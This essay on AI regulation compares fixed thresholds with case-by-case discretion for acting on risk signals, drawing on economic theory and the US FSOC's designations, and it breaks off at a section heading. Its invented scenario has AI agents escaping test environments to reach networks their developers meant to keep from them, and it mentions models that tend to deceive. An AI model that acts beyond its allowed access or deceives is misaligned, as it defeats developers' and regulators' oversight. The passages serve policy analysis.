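# Rules or regulatory discretion: how officials can act on AI risk signals when no threshold has been crossed

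## What does it mean to act on an AI risk signal without a trigger?

An AI risk signal is information suggesting but not proving that a danger from artificial intelligence is growing. Incident reports, test results and trends can all be signals. Some governments have begun to collect them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists the European Union, California and New York as places whose laws require reports from the developers of the most capable models. What officials may do with the reports is a separate question, and it becomes hard when the information is worrying but nothing has happened that the law names in advance as a reason to step in.

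A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that leads to a stated duty or action when it is met. Many triggers in AI law are thresholds, which are set levels on some measure, such as an amount of computing, a test score or a number of deaths. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor convened, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value.

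To act on an AI risk signal without a trigger is to use discretion when no rule requires action, usually under a standard such as "unreasonable risk". Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose whether and how to act within the limits a law sets. Rules and standards are both legal commands, but the legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules get their content before people act and standards get it afterwards. A 65 mph speed limit is a rule, and applying it takes little judgement because lawmakers have already settled what it requires. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, a general command whose content someone settles when applying it. A police officer has some discretion under either kind of law, since she can wave on a driver doing 67 in a 65 mph zone. A standard leaves her more to decide, because she has to work out what careful driving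 was in those conditions before she can say whether anyone broke the law.

In a hypothetical case, a state office receives incident reports from developers of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks by operating other software themselves. Developers test agents in closed environments, and sometimes an agent reaches a network or machine that its developer meant to keep from it. The office receives ten reports of such incidents in the first quarter of the year, twenty in the second and forty in the third. Nobody has been hurt and the damage is trivial. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths and money lost, and none of the seventy incidents comes near that threshold. SB 1047, a real California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a similarly high threshold. It defined "critical harms" as outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million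 in damage, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

### From a report to an intervention

Before those seventy reports can change what a developer does, someone has to collect the information, interpret it, decide that it warrants action, find legal authority to act and choose a remedy. Someone else has to be able to review the result.

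Reporting laws provide only for collecting risk signals, and even that coverage is patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four parts: the body that receives the report, the event that sets off the duty, the period for reporting and the consequence of failing to report. Of its 105 records on serious incidents, 78 confirmed that no provision existed, and the other 27 included recommendations as well as duties. Only three provisions stated both a period and a consequence.

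The wording of the reporting duty also determines which incidents the office learns about. An agent that leaves its test environment but harms nobody is a near miss, and the office would have received none of the seventy under a law that requires reports only of harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' arrangements, gives separate scores for coverage of near misses, the existence of an official channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing the information, published records of how officials handled incidents, and an official response. A country can have the channel and the duty without any official ever responding.

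The office then has to interpret the reports. An increase from ten to forty may mean that agents escape four times as often, that developers ran four times as many agents and the rate per run is unchanged, or that one large firm installed better monitoring in July. To distinguish these explanations, the office needs to know how many runs each developer made and how each one looks for escapes, and it needs staff who can ask. That costs money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate in the billions of dollars, over ten years, for the US cybersecurity agency CISA to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. It also points to low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as adverse reactions to vaccines, so part of an increase could come from firms starting to comply.

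Suppose the office does this work and concludes that the rate really has risen. The office cannot tell from the data alone whether the rise warrants action, because that depends on how much risk to accept and for what benefit. No trigger has been met, so the office does not have to consider the question. If it does and decides to act, it still needs a statute that lets it, since a power to receive reports does not include a power to give orders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early blueprint for the field, treats "visibility" for regulators and mechanisms to ensure compliance as separate building blocks. Its options for ensuring compliance include licences and sanctions on developers who breach safety standards. Such sanctions would not help the office in the invented case, because the developers reported as the law required. *The California Report*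 suggests that agencies look first to powers they already hold under laws unrelated to AI, and use the search to find out what is missing.

The remedy has to fit the problem too. An official might demand further tests, limit who may use the agents or order a pause. Some obvious remedies may fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, points out that rolling a system back requires a known safe state, and that an agent may already have taken steps nobody can reverse. The last step is review. The developer can contest the decision before a court or another body, and someone has to decide when a restriction ends.

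A reporting law can require only that reports be collected and still do what its drafters wanted. *The California Report* presents incident reporting as useful partly because it gives regulation a starting point without necessarily placing further requirements on anyone. It also takes seriously the criticism of "transparency washing", disclosure that changes nothing, and part of its answer is a concrete plan for analysing what firms disclose and basing decisions on it. This is sensible advice, but it draws on fields such as aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity, where agencies have handled reports for years.

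### Why fixed thresholds fit AI poorly, and what speaks for them

A trigger would settle much of this in advance. If the legislature had required the office to inspect developers once reports of escapes exceeded thirty in a quarter, the office would have inspected them in the third quarter, and nobody would have had to argue that forty was too many. The legislature would have made that decision, and granted the authority, when it passed the law. But it would have had to foresee, perhaps years earlier, that escapes from test environments were the thing to count.

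The best-known thresholds in AI law use training compute as a proxy for risk. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a less direct one. The legal think tank LawAI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, adds that a definition that uses one proxy for another can easily drift from its purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target.

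Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability since lawmakers first used it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, uses computing time to reason before it answers and does better on many tasks when it gets more time, so its performance depends partly on compute used after training. The much smaller o1-mini could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047, with its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers can also keep improving a model after release, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to reassess its risks when significant new information about its capabilities emerged.

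Even how to count the computing used in training is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that generated artificial training data, and whether a run that crashed and restarted counts twice. Each question has several possible answers, so two states could choose differently, and one could regulate a model that the other does not.

Measuring capability directly relies less on proxies, but test scores soon stop distinguishing leading models from others. Within months, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, so a small model could reach a score that had once identified a leading one. One draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024. According to LawAI, the drafters later replaced that clause, which had widened the bill, with a $100 million cost floor that narrowed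 it. Ball and Ramakrishnan found in 2025 that researchers disagreed about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about which results should cause alarm.

Some harm never shows up in a single event. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that advises people on their money or health and that an attacker has hijacked. Each exchange looks helpful, but over time the agent steers the user's beliefs and choices. A safeguard that inspects one exchange at a time finds nothing wrong. The law would miss the pattern in the seventy escapes in the same way if it looked at incidents one by one. A trigger based on totals can catch gradual harm, but only if someone knows beforehand which total to watch. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a similar problem with automatic shutdown switches, which work only if someone can anticipate and specify the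 events that should trip them. Often no one can do that for agents acting on their own in novel situations.

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. Developers can calculate training compute, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will apply. LawAI counts this strongly in favour of using compute. A fixed threshold also constrains officials, who cannot change it for a company they distrust. Lawmakers can also use thresholds to exempt those they don't want to burden, as US labour law does by exempting businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping.

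A compute threshold may catch too many models instead of too few. Sexton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and that 357 are projected to be above that level in 2030, with 239 above 10²⁶. An office that must scrutinise hundreds of models has less time for the few that matter. Lawmakers can raise the threshold, though, and Sexton still considers compute a workable proxy.

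How much the weaknesses of training compute as a measure matter depends on what it is used for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against letting it feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A rough number that anyone can check is good enough for deciding which developers must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace it with another number, such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research, which avoids the disputes over individual models. But neither number helps an official decide when to step in once the reports worry her, and the case for discretion is much stronger for that decision.

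### Who draws the line, and when

When officials use discretion, someone still draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, but later and case by case, under a general standard. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) is an unusually clear example. Montana law at the time set no numerical speed limit for the highway in question and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road with almost no traffic, and gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills, curves and frost heaves, but he offered no opinion on what speed would have been right.

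When the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would be legal on a clear day, in a sound car, on a dry and quiet interstate, he could not say either. He replied that it would depend on the place and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, with no specific guidelines on when speed became a violation. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague because it gave drivers no fair notice and left police, judges and juries to decide case by case how fast was too fast.

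Stanko faced a criminal charge, and a court might accept looser wording behind a regulator's order to a company, but a vague standard works the same way in both settings. Suppose the office in the invented case may act on "unreasonable risk", and it does nothing in the second quarter but orders inspections in the third. It has set the line somewhere between twenty reports and forty, and the developers learn this when the inspectors arrive. If the office also does nothing in the third quarter, it has set the line somewhere above forty and doesn't have to tell anyone.

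A law can combine a numerical limit with a standard. A later version of the same statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions, MCA*, sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary public highways, but even below those limits it requires a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions. A driver doing 60 on ice can therefore break the law without exceeding either limit. Similarly, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Sexton notes that California and New York adopted their higher threshold without an explicit power to designate models below it.

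## When does case-by-case judgement work better than a fixed rule?

Lawmakers who choose between a fixed rule and a general standard are partly choosing when to decide what the law requires. Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write, since someone has to study the problem first. Standards take more work to use, because firms have to figure out what the law will require of them, and a regulator or court then has to figure it out again. The legislature writes the law only once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case. Which option takes less effort overall therefore depends largely on how often cases arise and how similar they are.

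If a detailed rule on escapes by AI agents cost $5 million more to write than a standard and saved $50,000 each time someone applied it, it would pay for itself after 100 cases. In general, a rule is cheaper when n × s > F, where F is the extra cost of writing it, s is the saving per case and n is the number of cases it settles before it goes out of date. Both varied cases and fast-changing technology reduce n. If escapes come in ten kinds, and each needs its own study and $5 million provision, then each provision needs 100 cases of its own kind to pay for itself. If the technology changes so fast that the rule lasts only two years, those cases have to arrive within two years.

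Kaplow's reasoning favours rules for situations that recur often. Speed limits are a clear example, since millions of drivers do much the same thing on the same roads for decades. A rule on when to restrict a leading AI model is probably harder to justify, because few companies train such models and the facts that would justify an order against one of them may never recur. But developers file similar reports every quarter, so a rule on what to report and by when would apply repeatedly. This supports using rules to collect signals and a standard to decide how to act on them.

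Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is, which favours rules. The drivers in Montana had no practical way to ask what speed was "reasonable and proper". A large AI developer has lawyers and can telephone the regulator, so a vague standard is less of a problem for it, although it may be a serious problem for a small developer.

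Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow attributes this mostly to how simple a law is, which is separate from whether its content is set before or after the conduct it governs. A speed limit could vary with rain, traffic and the age of the car and still be a rule. But drafters can write exceptions only for cases they have imagined, so extra detail does little to address the unforeseen cases that are common in frontier AI.

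### Promises that officials cannot keep

People decide what to do now partly by predicting what officials will do later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that economists had overlooked this in a simple argument for leaving officials free. They had argued that an official with discretion can follow a good rule anyway, and can depart from it whenever something else would be better. Fischer (1988), reviewing the debate over monetary policy, writes that discretion seemed to dominate rules in this way until 1977.

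One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, and it doesn't want to pay for dams and levees. If people were sure that flood protection would never come, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the best policy left is to protect them. Builders expect this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The government makes the best choice available at each point and still ends up with the result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

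The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S the welfare of society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. An official who chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled. She adjusts π₂ until a small change would bring no further gain:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

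(X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people respond to policy.) An official who could bind herself at the start would include another term in that sum:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The first factor is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour, such as people building houses because they expect levees. The bracket is the value of that behaviour to society. By the second period the houses are already built, so an official with discretion leaves the term out. Her choice matches the best plan only if the term is zero, which happens when expectations don't affect earlier decisions or when those decisions make no difference to society.

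Kydland and Prescott apply their argument mainly to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that treats those expectations as fixed is tempted to keep raising inflation until the harm outweighs the gain in jobs. People learn to expect that rate, so the country ends up with high inflation and no fewer unemployed. A government required to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

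Economists call this the time consistency problem, and it can arise without bad officials. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize partly for this work, and the prize committee wrote that many policy decisions have this problem. Money and Banking's short primer, *Time Consistency*, includes bank regulation among its examples.

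AI developers could put a regulator in the same position as the flood engineers. Suppose a company sells its agents to hospitals and payroll offices before anyone has tested them properly. Once those customers depend on the agents, an order to withdraw them would do real harm, and an official who weighs each case on its merits may well let them stay. A company that expects this has a reason to sell quickly. A fixed requirement to pass certain tests before selling agents to hospitals would be the equivalent of a ban on building in the flood plain.

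A promise of leniency has the same problem. To get candid incident reports, the office in the invented case might tell developers that it will never use a report against the firm that filed it. But if forty reports then arrive in one quarter, the office's best choice is to break that promise and use them. Developers who foresee this will define an "escape" narrowly from the start. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about patents. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone may copy it, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected this. Patent law therefore commits the state in advance to protecting inventors, and a promise to protect candid reporters would need a similar commitment in statute.

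### Investors and the case for predictability

The theoretical case for predictability rests on how people respond to the policies they expect. Writing during the energy crisis of the 1970s, Kydland and Prescott suspected that investors were avoiding new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued that such a tax could not affect decisions already made. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but pointed out that future investors would expect the same treatment.

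An AI developer that has spent a billion dollars training a model is like an oil company that has finished drilling a well, because an order against using the result cannot change what was already spent. Officials can therefore underestimate the harm of blocking the model's release, which includes the loss of projects that other companies drop for fear of similar orders. The size of that loss is an empirical question, and Kydland and Prescott only suspected such an effect in the oil industry and did not measure it. Some of the discouragement may also be welcome, if the dropped projects would have been dangerous. The harm arises when careful companies cannot tell in advance whether they will get the same orders as careless ones.

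Kydland and Prescott's remedy is harder to transfer to AI. They wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and they wanted changes to be slow "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. A two-year delay is awkward in a field where a small model has matched a leading one within months. The exception for emergencies also brings back discretion, because somebody has to decide whether forty escapes in a quarter amount to an emergency.

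They advised policymakers who don't understand the system they are steering to choose a passive course, such as steady growth in the money supply. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI. A fixed policy could let every developer release any model, or it could require tests before every release. Both options are simple and predictable, but they place the risk on different people.

### How firms respond to being watched

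Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for business investment. In each round, economists estimated how firms invested, and the government picked the best credit for that behaviour. Firms then changed their behaviour in response, and the economists estimated it again. In one simulation, performance improved over the first two rounds. After the third, it got worse and settled clearly below what the government would have achieved by leaving the credit alone. In another, the economy swung more widely with every round.

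Incident reports could mislead an office in the same way. If forty reports in one quarter lead to inspections, developers have a reason to report fewer incidents in the next. The office might then see twenty-five reports and relax, even if agents were escaping as often as before.

A published trigger makes it easier for developers to avoid inspection because they know which number to stay under. If inspections begin above thirty reports, a company near the limit can record an escape as a testing error, combine several escapes in one report or delay the last report until the next quarter. Under a standard, staying below a particular number doesn't rule out an inspection, and an official who notices totals bunching just below thirty can treat that pattern as a signal.

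But companies can exploit a standard too. A developer usually knows much better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost and how its own agents behave. If the law requires reasonable safeguards, the developer can exaggerate their cost and play down its agents' behaviour. A fixed rule gives it less to argue about. Discretion is therefore a good defence against gaming only if officials can check what companies tell them.

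Officials also have their own interests, which can lead them to favour some companies. Kydland and Prescott's argument leaves this out because it assumes a government that wants what is best for society. Under a loose standard, an official can inspect a company that criticised her and spare one that is building a data centre in her home town. If she decides hundreds of similar cases, a court can compare them and ask why two companies were treated differently. If she decides only a handful of varied cases, she can nearly always point to some difference between them. On Kaplow's reasoning, having few and varied cases makes a standard cheap for frontier AI, but it also makes favouritism hard to prove.

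Fixed rules give AI companies less protection against being singled out than they give drivers. A speed limit applies to so many drivers that nobody can aim it at one of them. But if only one company has trained a model above a certain size, a rule for models above that size is in effect an order against that company. Officials therefore need to give reasons and have their decisions reviewed, whether they set a rule or decide case by case.

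### Working out whether to act

A standard such as "unreasonable risk" still leaves the official to decide whether forty reports are enough. A short calculation shows what that decision depends on. She should act if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss if it is, e is the share of that loss that her action would avert and C is the cost of acting. The left side is the loss she can expect to prevent.

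The figures for the invented case are purely illustrative. The office thinks there is a 10% chance that the escapes are early signs of a danger that would cause $100 billion in damage (L). Restricting the agents would avert half (e) of the damage and would cost $2 billion (C) in delay and lost use. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion, which is more than the cost, so the office should act. The break-even probability is C/(e × L) = 2/50, or 4%.

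The same figures give the expected cost of each choice. If the office never acts, it faces a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected cost of $10 billion. If it acts now, it pays $2 billion for certain and still faces a 10% chance of losing the $50 billion that the restriction doesn't prevent, for a total expected cost of $7 billion.

An official can therefore be 90% sure that nothing is wrong and still be right to restrict the agents. If the law required her to find the danger more likely than not, she would have to wait until p passed 50%, when the restriction would save an expected $25 billion for every $2 billion it cost.

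Nobody can measure p precisely for a danger that has never occurred, but the calculation shows how precise the estimate has to be. If one expert puts p at 6% and another at 30%, both estimates are above 4%, so both experts should prefer a restriction to doing nothing. If the estimates are 1% and 6%, the disagreement matters because only the second expert should prefer a restriction.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain, and it moves the break-even point in inverse proportion. With e at 0.5 and C at $2 billion:

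| Loss if the danger is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 20% |
| $50 billion | 8% |
| $100 billion | 4% |
| $400 billion | 1% |
| $1,000 billion | 0.4% |

When several values of L are possible, the office should use their average, provided that L and p vary independently and the office cares only about expected losses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a real danger would cost $20 billion and a 10% chance that it would cost $820 billion. The average is $100 billion, so the break-even point is still 4% and the office should still act when p is 10%. The case for acting depends entirely on the possible $820 billion loss. If a real danger were certain to cost $20 billion, the office should leave the agents alone, because the restriction would cost $2 billion and save an expected $1 billion.

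That makes the formula easy to abuse. An official who can freely choose the size of the loss (L) can justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster, and a court will find it hard to contradict her. A partial answer is to demand more evidence about the probability (p), which tests and incident records can inform, and to be most sceptical of an expensive order that depends on a tiny p and an enormous L.

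C, the cost of acting, should include the investments that other companies abandon because of the order, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. Developers can also raise C. If a company gets its agents into enough hospitals to push the cost of a restriction from $2 billion to $6 billion, the break-even probability rises from 4% to 12%. An office that puts the probability of danger at 10% would restrict the agents before this expansion but not after it, so the company would avoid intervention by moving fast. A fixed condition on release prevents this because it applies while C is still low.

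### What a month's wait is worth

The office may do better to test the agents first than to restrict them at once or never. Suppose a test takes a month, detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. The office will restrict the agents only if the test is positive.

The danger is real in ten out of 100 situations like this one. The test detects eight of those ten and raises false alarms in nine of the 90 harmless situations, so the office imposes 17 restrictions at a total cost of $34 billion. Losses are $50 billion in each of the eight real cases the test catches and $100 billion in each of the two it misses, or $600 billion altogether. The total is $634 billion, or $6.34 billion per situation, compared with $7 billion for acting at once. Waiting is cheaper because the savings on needless restrictions exceed the extra losses from the dangers the test misses.

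So far this assumes that nothing happens during the month. Let q be the share of the danger that strikes within it, meaning the chance that a real danger does its damage before the result arrives. Such a danger costs the full $100 billion. One that holds off until the result costs $61.6 billion on average: $60 billion in damage, plus $1.6 billion because the office pays for a restriction in 80% of those cases. The difference is $38.4 billion, and the danger is real only 10% of the time, so the expected cost of waiting is

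6.34 + 3.84q

in billions of dollars. This is less than 7 as long as q is below about 17%. A danger that will probably take years to develop leaves time for the test. If there is a one-in-four chance that it strikes within the month, the office should act now.

The test helps because it can change the decision. With q at zero, a positive result raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 47%, while a negative result lowers it to about 2.4%, below the 4% at which a restriction breaks even. If the office would restrict the agents whatever the result, the month spent on the test would be wasted.

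Asking for evidence is the best choice when p is between about 0.5% and 16%, assuming the test costs nothing and q is zero. Below that range, p would stay under 4% even after a positive result, and above it, p would stay over 4% even after a negative one. If the test costs $100 million, the range narrows only slightly, to between about 0.8% and 15%.

A legislature could therefore reasonably let an office demand evidence on much weaker grounds than it needs to impose a restriction. With these figures, a suspicion of 1% justifies a test but falls far short of justifying a $2 billion order. If the law requires the same finding for both, the office must either impose a restriction it cannot yet justify or do nothing. The office could also publish its estimates and explain any departure from them, a form of guided discretion.

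The power to demand a developer's data is more useful if it comes with a deadline for answering. If a danger has a one-in-four chance of striking within a month, waiting a month for the test has an expected cost of $7.3 billion, which is more than that of acting now. If the developer has to hand over its data at once and the test takes a week, the chance of the danger striking in that time is around 7% and the expected cost drops to about $6.6 billion. A developer that can delay its answer can make the chance of the danger striking before the test is finished too high for the test to be worth waiting for.

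An interim limit can also protect the public during the test. Suppose a one-month limit on the agents costs $200 million and prevents half of the damage that would otherwise occur that month. The expected saving is $5q billion, which exceeds the cost if q is above 4%. This assumes that the limit prevents the damage rather than just delaying it.

### When neither the harm nor the cost is reversible

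The idea that waiting itself has value comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions to develop natural areas whose future worth is unknown. A valley left wild this year can still be flooded for a reservoir next year, but flooding is hard to reverse. If people may learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, flooding it now means giving up the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", and losing it counts against development.

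Delay has this value only if it brings information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. An office that sets its forty reports aside for a month will learn little unless somebody runs a test or asks the developers how they count.

Delay can also cost more than the information is worth. *What's the Option?* distinguishes the value of learning to someone who has already chosen to keep the options open from the net value of keeping them open. In the invented case, suppose q is 10%. Waiting a month without a test and then restricting the agents would cost $7.48 billion, while waiting for the test would cost $6.72 billion, so the test is worth $0.76 billion to an office that has already decided to wait. But waiting instead of acting now adds $0.48 billion in expected cost, which reduces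 the net gain from waiting for the test to $0.28 billion.

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports caution in their setting because the irreversible step is the development, but a regulator may face irreversible consequences whether it acts or waits. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility and that "they work in opposite directions". A power station that has installed expensive filters cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. Damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which is a reason to require them now. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses both effects.

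Pindyck's model contains both. A pollutant accumulates, and the yearly harm from each unit, θ, drifts unpredictably over time. The government can end the emissions permanently by paying a cost that it will never recover. It should do so once θ reaches

θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × k(r − α)(r + δ − α)/β

Here k is the cost of permanently removing one unit of emissions, r is the discount rate, α is the expected growth rate of the harm, δ is the rate at which the pollutant disappears, and β is the share of emissions that adds to the stock. The first bracket adjusts for uncertainty, and everything after it is the ordinary cost-benefit answer. Because γ is always greater than 1, the adjustment raises the level of harm at which the government should act.

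With a discount rate of 4%, no expected growth in the harm and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary break-even level. At 40% volatility, the required level rises to about 3.7 times break-even. Longer-lasting damage lowers the required level. If the pollutant never disappears, instead of disappearing at 4% a year, the level falls by half, which at 20% volatility exactly cancels the effect of the uncertainty.

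Which effect is larger therefore depends on the case. Pindyck cites a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which faster learning lowers initial emissions if policy has no sunk cost. If the policy cost is partly sunk, the effect of uncertainty could be in either direction. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the effect of sunk policy costs is often larger, and re-examines that finding for environments with a tipping point that policy could avoid. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* applies the logic of sunk costs to regulation generally, treating a decision to regulate as an investment that is hard to undo.

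This reasoning fits some AI restrictions much better than others. In Pindyck's basic model, the government acts once and for all and can never recover the cost. A permanent ban on a line of research comes close, since the company may dismiss the team, whose members then take their knowledge elsewhere. There is a strong case for waiting to learn more before imposing such a ban. A four-week limit on who may use an agent is mostly reversible, so it has little of the sunk cost that justifies delay.

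Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible, like flooding the valley, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator who delays publication by a month while a test runs keeps both choices open. If the result is reassuring, the developer can still publish, a month later than planned.

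## What happened when US financial regulators could designate firms case by case?

Since 2010, US financial regulators have been able to designate a company (place it by name under extra duties or restrictions) without waiting for a trigger. Congress gave this power to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which it created in the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. In that crisis, trouble at large financial companies that were not banks, such as the insurer AIG, spread to the rest of the financial system. The council's ten voting members include the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an independent insurance expert.

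The council restates in the Federal Register (2026) that one of its purposes is to end the expectation that the government will shield large companies' investors and creditors from losses. That expectation encourages risky lending and borrowing.

The council designated four such companies in 2013 and 2014. All four designations have ended, and it has designated no others since.

### What section 113 allows

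Section 113 of the Act, which appears as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* in the US Code (2011), gives the council two grounds for designating a company. The council may act if serious financial trouble at the company ("material financial distress") could threaten the financial stability of the United States. It may also act if the company's size, links with other firms or mix of activities could threaten that stability, even while the company is healthy. Both grounds require only that the company "could pose a threat", so the council does not have to show that trouble is likely or has begun.

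The council must consider ten factors, including how much the company has borrowed relative to its own funds, how far it relies on short-term funding, how closely it is tied to other large financial firms and how much supervision it already has. The council may also consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. None of the factors has a numerical threshold or a weight, so no level of borrowing requires the council to designate a company or protects the company from designation.

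The same law does use numbers elsewhere. A company is eligible for designation only if at least 85% of its revenues or assets come from financial activities. This rules out AI developers, although the council has a working group on AI, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting. Neighbouring sections of the US Code set fixed amounts for banks. The council can require reports from any bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets, a threshold that Congress raised from $50 billion in 2018. Some companies come under Federal Reserve supervision automatically. If a bank holding company had $50 billion in assets at the start of 2010, took money from the government's main bank rescue programme and later stopped being a bank holding company, the law treats it as if the council had designated it.

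Congress therefore wrote rules for the firms it could identify in advance and left the rest to regulators' judgement. This roughly matches Kaplow's reasoning about frequent and rare cases.

To designate a company, the council needs the votes of two-thirds of its serving members, or seven votes when every seat is filled. The majority must include the chair, who is the Treasury secretary and can therefore block any designation alone. The council must first send the company a written explanation. The company then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, the council has 30 days to hold one, and it must give a final decision with reasons within 60 days of the hearing. The hearing can take place entirely on paper. In an emergency, the same two-thirds majority can skip these steps if it tells the company within 24 hours and offers a hearing afterwards. The council has never used this emergency power.

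A designated company can sue within 30 days of the final decision. The court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Judges check that the council considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally, but they may not substitute their own view of the risk. The council must reconsider each designation at least once a year and can rescind it by another two-thirds vote.

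A designated company has to register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days. The Federal Reserve then sets requirements on matters such as capital, ready cash, risk management and plans for winding the company up if it fails. Designation does not close the company or ban any of its products. Congress told the council that, when it recommends these requirements, a small change in a company's size or borrowing should not bring a large change in its duties.

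### Four designations and how they ended

The council's 2012 guidance set out a three-stage process. Staff first screened a large group of companies, passing those that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Crossing the thresholds brought no new duties. Staff used them only to choose which companies to examine further, which is the role that *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes for compute in AI regulation. Staff then ranked the remaining companies using information from regulators and public sources. Companies learned that they were under review only if they reached the third stage, an in-depth evaluation.

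Four companies went through all three stages and were still judged a possible threat:

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | Vote of the council |
| GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | June 2016 | Vote of the council, after the company had shed over half its assets |
| Prudential, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | Vote of the council |
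| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

The MetLife case shows how long the process could take. As Judge Rosemary Collyer recounts in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), the council told the company in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage of the council's review. Over the next year or so, staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and made the designation final on 18 December by nine votes to one, with the independent insurance expert dissenting.

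Designating the company took 17 months, but its right to a hearing accounts for little of the delay. The council took nearly 14 months to propose the designation, and the statute sets no deadline for that stage. The steps with deadlines took three and a half months.

When the process ended, nobody could tell MetLife what designation would require, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for designated insurers. The council argued that the law allowed it to designate a firm before those standards were written.

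### Why the court set aside MetLife's designation

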